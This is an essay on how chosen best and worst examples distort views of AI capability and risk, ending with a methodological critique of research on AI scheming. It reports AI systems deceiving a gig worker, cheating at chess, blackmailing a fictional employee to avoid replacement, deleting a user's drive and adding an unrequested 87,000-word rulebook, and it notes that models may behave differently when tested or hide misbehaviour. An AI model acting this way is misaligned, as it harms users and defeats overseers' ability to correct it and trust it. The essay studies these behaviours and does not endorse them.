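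Others link faster progress to danger more directly. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

### Trusted too soon

Other people fear AI because of what it does badly. Bowman warns that hype can encourage people to use unreliable systems recklessly where mistakes matter. Morris and colleagues describe how this could happen to an individual user, who sees a brilliant result, assumes the system must be at least competent at easier things, and stops checking its work.

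Mitchell gives the example of a neural network that, according to a 2018 paper, classified images of skin lesions very accurately. But the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy figure would not have known that the system might fail on patients photographed without a ruler.

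That network is too old to be evidence about current AI, and so are many of the failures people still quote. But there are newer cases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that a coding tool from Google deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs and client work.

Showcasing successes is especially harmful on this view, because it persuades people to trust a system whose failures then hurt them. Hunting for failures helps, as long as the people deciding whether to use the system learn about them. Someone who believes AI is too weak to be dangerous may therefore publish a clip of a failure to reassure people, while someone who fears AI's mistakes may publish the same clip to warn them.

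### Strong in one place and blind in another

The remaining argument depends on a peak and a trough occurring in the same system. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system might have superhuman skill at coding or science but lack the common sense to use it safely, and so pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They also describe a model that is good at cyberattacks but bad at resisting users who try to trick it into helping. Coey similarly pairs skill at explaining bioweapons with poor judgment about why somebody is asking.

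This danger depends on which abilities are uneven, and *J* doesn't measure that. A system that is very good at cyberattacks and very bad at recognizing bad intentions can have the same *J* as one that is very good at writing sonnets and very bad at counting letters.

The best and worst results also have to come from the same system. A new model's best result and an old model's worst don't show that any one system is both that capable and that flawed, and neither do a success with one group of settings and a failure with another.

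Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, provides a harmless example that passes this test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes trying Anthropic's new model before its release. He first asked it for "the most impressive thing I can share", which is a clear case of showcase selection. He considers the model almost an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines here as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He treats expert-level work as typical of the model and no longer thinks its weaknesses are mainly simple errors.

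But Mollick also describes failures in the projects that succeeded. When asked to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course by the poet W. H. Auden, Fable 5.2 did work that he thinks would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game with bells. Mollick had to find every problem himself, though the model then fixed each one in minutes.

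Mollick also had the model lead a team of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), he then told it to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. It created a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook. 新智元 concludes that the model can complete a very complicated task but doesn't stop when it should. Nothing bad happened, but the same behavior could cause trouble in a power company.

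Others may find it hard to check such accounts. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, found the demonstration convincing and recommended it especially to skeptics. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he says he couldn't afford to use the model for more than a few minutes at a time, so he had to rely on Mollick's honesty, which he thought was fair.

If selecting AI's best and worst results makes it look more uneven than it is, people will draw some conclusions that are too alarming and others that are too reassuring. They will overestimate how often great skill comes with terrible judgment. They will also overestimate how much the gaps in AI's abilities protect them, because people rarely post the ordinary results that show whether a system can get through the dull middle steps of a long plan.

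### Skeptics who worry and promoters who don't

How impressed people are by AI does not determine whether they fear it. Marcus doubts AI's abilities but also worries about its risks. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen predicted that AI would improve almost everything people care about, and dismissed the idea that it would decide to kill humanity as a category error.

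Forecasts don't separate the worried from the unworried either. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet they agreed that the difference in probability wasn't huge and that civilization needs a plan that makes sense in either case.

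Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, likens enthusiasts to "doomers" because both exaggerate what AI can do. That is a fair criticism of anyone who describes today's chatbots as close to controlling people's minds. It is less fair to those who fear future systems, since they can accept every failure on a skeptic's list and still expect the next model to be dangerous.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" skeptic as someone who accepts AI's most impressive results and doubts only that superintelligence will arrive soon and transform the world almost at once. These results include thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities and a proof, found by a mathematician at Anthropic with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams leans toward this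 kind of skepticism, but thinks its best arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. Because none of these arguments is conclusive, he wants collective decisions to give heavy weight to the possibility that the believers are right.

Williams and Mitchell both choose examples of past forecasts to judge whom to trust. Mitchell recalls Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. Williams recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, though it did win. He adds that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 held up surprisingly well.

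Comparing the two sides' forecasts fairly would also require scoring all of them. A 2.3% forecast for something that happened is a bad sign, but a forecaster who correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of forty unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. And if hundreds of people write scenarios, readers will remember the ones that came true.

### When one example is enough

A single success can show that AI is able to do something, but a single failure doesn't show that it can't, because a better prompt, different settings or another try might have worked. GPT-5.5, for example, passed the car wash question only with extended reasoning turned on. This difference between successes and failures as evidence gives an advantage to people who argue that a dangerous ability exists.

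A single failure is stronger evidence about a system's reliability than a single success, because it disproves the claim that the system never makes that mistake. One success is very weak evidence of how often the system gets things right.

Coey's useful rule is that the best case matters when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof or a new drug that people can check easily, and the worst case matters when one failure can be ruinous. If a chatbot helps drive somebody into psychosis, other users' pleasant conversations don't make up for the harm to that person and their family. Looking only at the extreme isn't a mistake in such cases.

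An extreme example doesn't show how often to expect another. Suppose a system makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 uses, on average. Someone who uses it ten times a day will go about three years between such mistakes, while a company that uses it a million times a day will get about 100 daily. Neither can decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk without knowing the rate.

People can estimate an upper limit on a success rate even if they have seen no successes. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra failed in 172 attempts at 56 of Erdős's conjectures, so its average success rate on attempts of that kind is probably below about 1.7%. Those 172 failures are much better evidence of a limit than one failed proof.

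The same arithmetic makes clean safety tests less reassuring. A model that behaves well in 300 independent tests could still misbehave 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million uses. That assumes the tests resemble ordinary use. A model that behaves differently when it seems to be being tested could misbehave much more often.

Coey argues that judging a very jagged AI system by its worst results is closer to the opposite of caution, though people who do it often think of it as cautious, because the worst result is the last to reach the human level. Anyone who waits for the last silly mistake to disappear before worrying will therefore wait far too long. In the bell-curve example with a *J* of 1 and 1,000 tasks, when the system's worst result matches the average person, its average result will be 3.2 human standard deviations above that level and its best about 6.5, ignoring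 clipping.

If the true *J* is half as large, the average at that point will be 1.6 standard deviations above the human level, so the delay is shorter but still considerable. This makes worst-case evaluation a bad way to decide whether AI has become powerful, though not a bad way to decide whether to let AI fly a plane.

### Whether underclaiming or hype does more harm

Bowman worried about this delay in 2021. Bowman argued that people can't prepare for the effects of advanced AI without an accurate idea of what it can already do, and that outsiders are unlikely to act on warnings from researchers who won't admit that the technology is improving. Underclaiming could make fears about AI sound like worrying about "overpopulation on mars", a comparison the AI researcher Andrew Ng had made. Bowman thought an accurate account of AI's abilities would help even if the fears were unjustified, because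 it could free money for other problems and ease the pressure for needless regulation.

Underclaiming can also defeat its own purpose. A researcher who wants a company to stop using a biased system may say that it doesn't work. But the company can see that the system does what it was bought to do, especially if the bias harms other people. The company then has a reason to distrust the researcher's next warning, even if it is accurate.

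An obvious reply is that companies exaggerate AI's abilities far more loudly than academics belittle them, and that people are now buying AI because of those exaggerations. Sharoff calls underclaiming a reasonable caution and a necessary counterweight. Sharoff's example is Microsoft's 2018 claim that its translation system had reached "human parity", which other researchers showed was based on a badly designed experiment. But Sharoff also recognizes that underclaiming neglects steady improvement and relies on trick questions. By 2025, the claim about translation looked much more reasonable.

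Bowman criticizes the same translation claim and agrees that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the media. The two differ mainly over whether understatement is a useful response to hype.

Examples of AI successes and failures can balance each other if one person sees both before making a decision, but they do this poorly when different people see different examples and make separate decisions. A hospital that has seen only successes may buy a system that isn't ready, while a legislature that has seen only failures may put off preparing for a better one. Their average opinion might be accurate, but both will have made mistakes that don't offset each other.

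Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a model's failure should make clear what kind of model it was, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a model like it. Bowman deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and eliminate failures. An old success is therefore better evidence about today's AI than an old failure is. But it still matters how somebody set up the test behind a success, since a company can arrange a demonstration as carefully as a critic can design a test to trick a model.

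### Anecdotes about scheming

Researchers who study AI risk also hunt for failures, but they usually look for bad behavior rather than low ability. Much of their attention has gone to scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers or users don't want.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and the field soon lost its funding.

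Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in research on scheming. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a gig worker, but people who retell it rarely mention that a researcher had suggested hiring one and did the web browsing. Other papers report how often a behavior occurred but mostly discuss their most striking transcripts. The team recommends that researchers say how often they saw a behavior and under what circumstances.

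Measuring how often a behavior occurs can support an alarming claim as well as weaken one. The team accepts one report's claim that OpenAI's o3 often tried to cheat at chess, because it did so in 74% of games. The same report also used "often" for DeepSeek R1, which tried to cheat in 8% of games. The team says it wants better methods because it thinks the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

According to the post *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, some researchers thought the paper summed up problems they had complained about for years, while others said privately that it missed the point. The post describes the paper's recommendations as hard to argue with.

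Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes replies from Anthropic researchers behind a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. Lynch said the team closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but never told the model to choose it, and that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger said they stated prominently that the finding came from a stress test and didn't represent normal use. He also argued that researchers shouldn't necessarily be blamed when others misread their results.

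Both sides have a point because they are defending different claims. To find out whether a model can ever behave this way, researchers should search for the scenario most likely to bring out the behavior, and one clear case is enough. Coey's rule also supports searching for the worst case when a single failure could be ruinous.

A search of this kind can't show how inclined a model is to misbehave in general, even if the researchers report a percentage. Suppose they try 100 scenarios, and the model behaves badly in 80% of the runs of one and never in the others. If they publish only that scenario, they can accurately report a rate of 80%, but the rate across all the scenarios is 0.8%. Readers need to know how many scenarios the researchers tried, as well as how many times they ran the one they published.

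Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looked for evidence outside the laboratory. They collected almost 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the team counted 698 incidents with scores of at least 5. These included behavior "related" to scheming, such as disobeying an instruction without hiding it.

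Most of the incidents were mild. About three quarters scored exactly 5, only one scored 8 and none scored 9. The team found no catastrophic cases, and most of the harm was limited or easy to undo. They describe the incidents as proof that such behavior exists outside experiments, a claim that chosen examples can support. They admit that some reports may be fake or exaggerated, though they told the model to give doubtful ones low scores.

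The trend is harder to interpret. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. The team thinks this may reflect a real increase, because models became more prone to misbehave or more people were using agents, but that it could also reflect more attention and better reporting. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the rate per task would not have risen.

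The figure of 698 out of 3.4 million is also not a rate of misbehavior. The team searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or for reactions such as shock and fear. That search would seldom have found a post about an agent that did its job uneventfully, and few people would write one anyway.

The count may also be too low, because people can post only what they notice. The team found no clear cases of models misrepresenting their own reasoning, and suggests that such cases may be too subtle to spot outside an experiment. If an agent hid its behavior successfully, its user would have nothing to post, so a future fall in reports could mean that agents had become more obedient or better at concealment.
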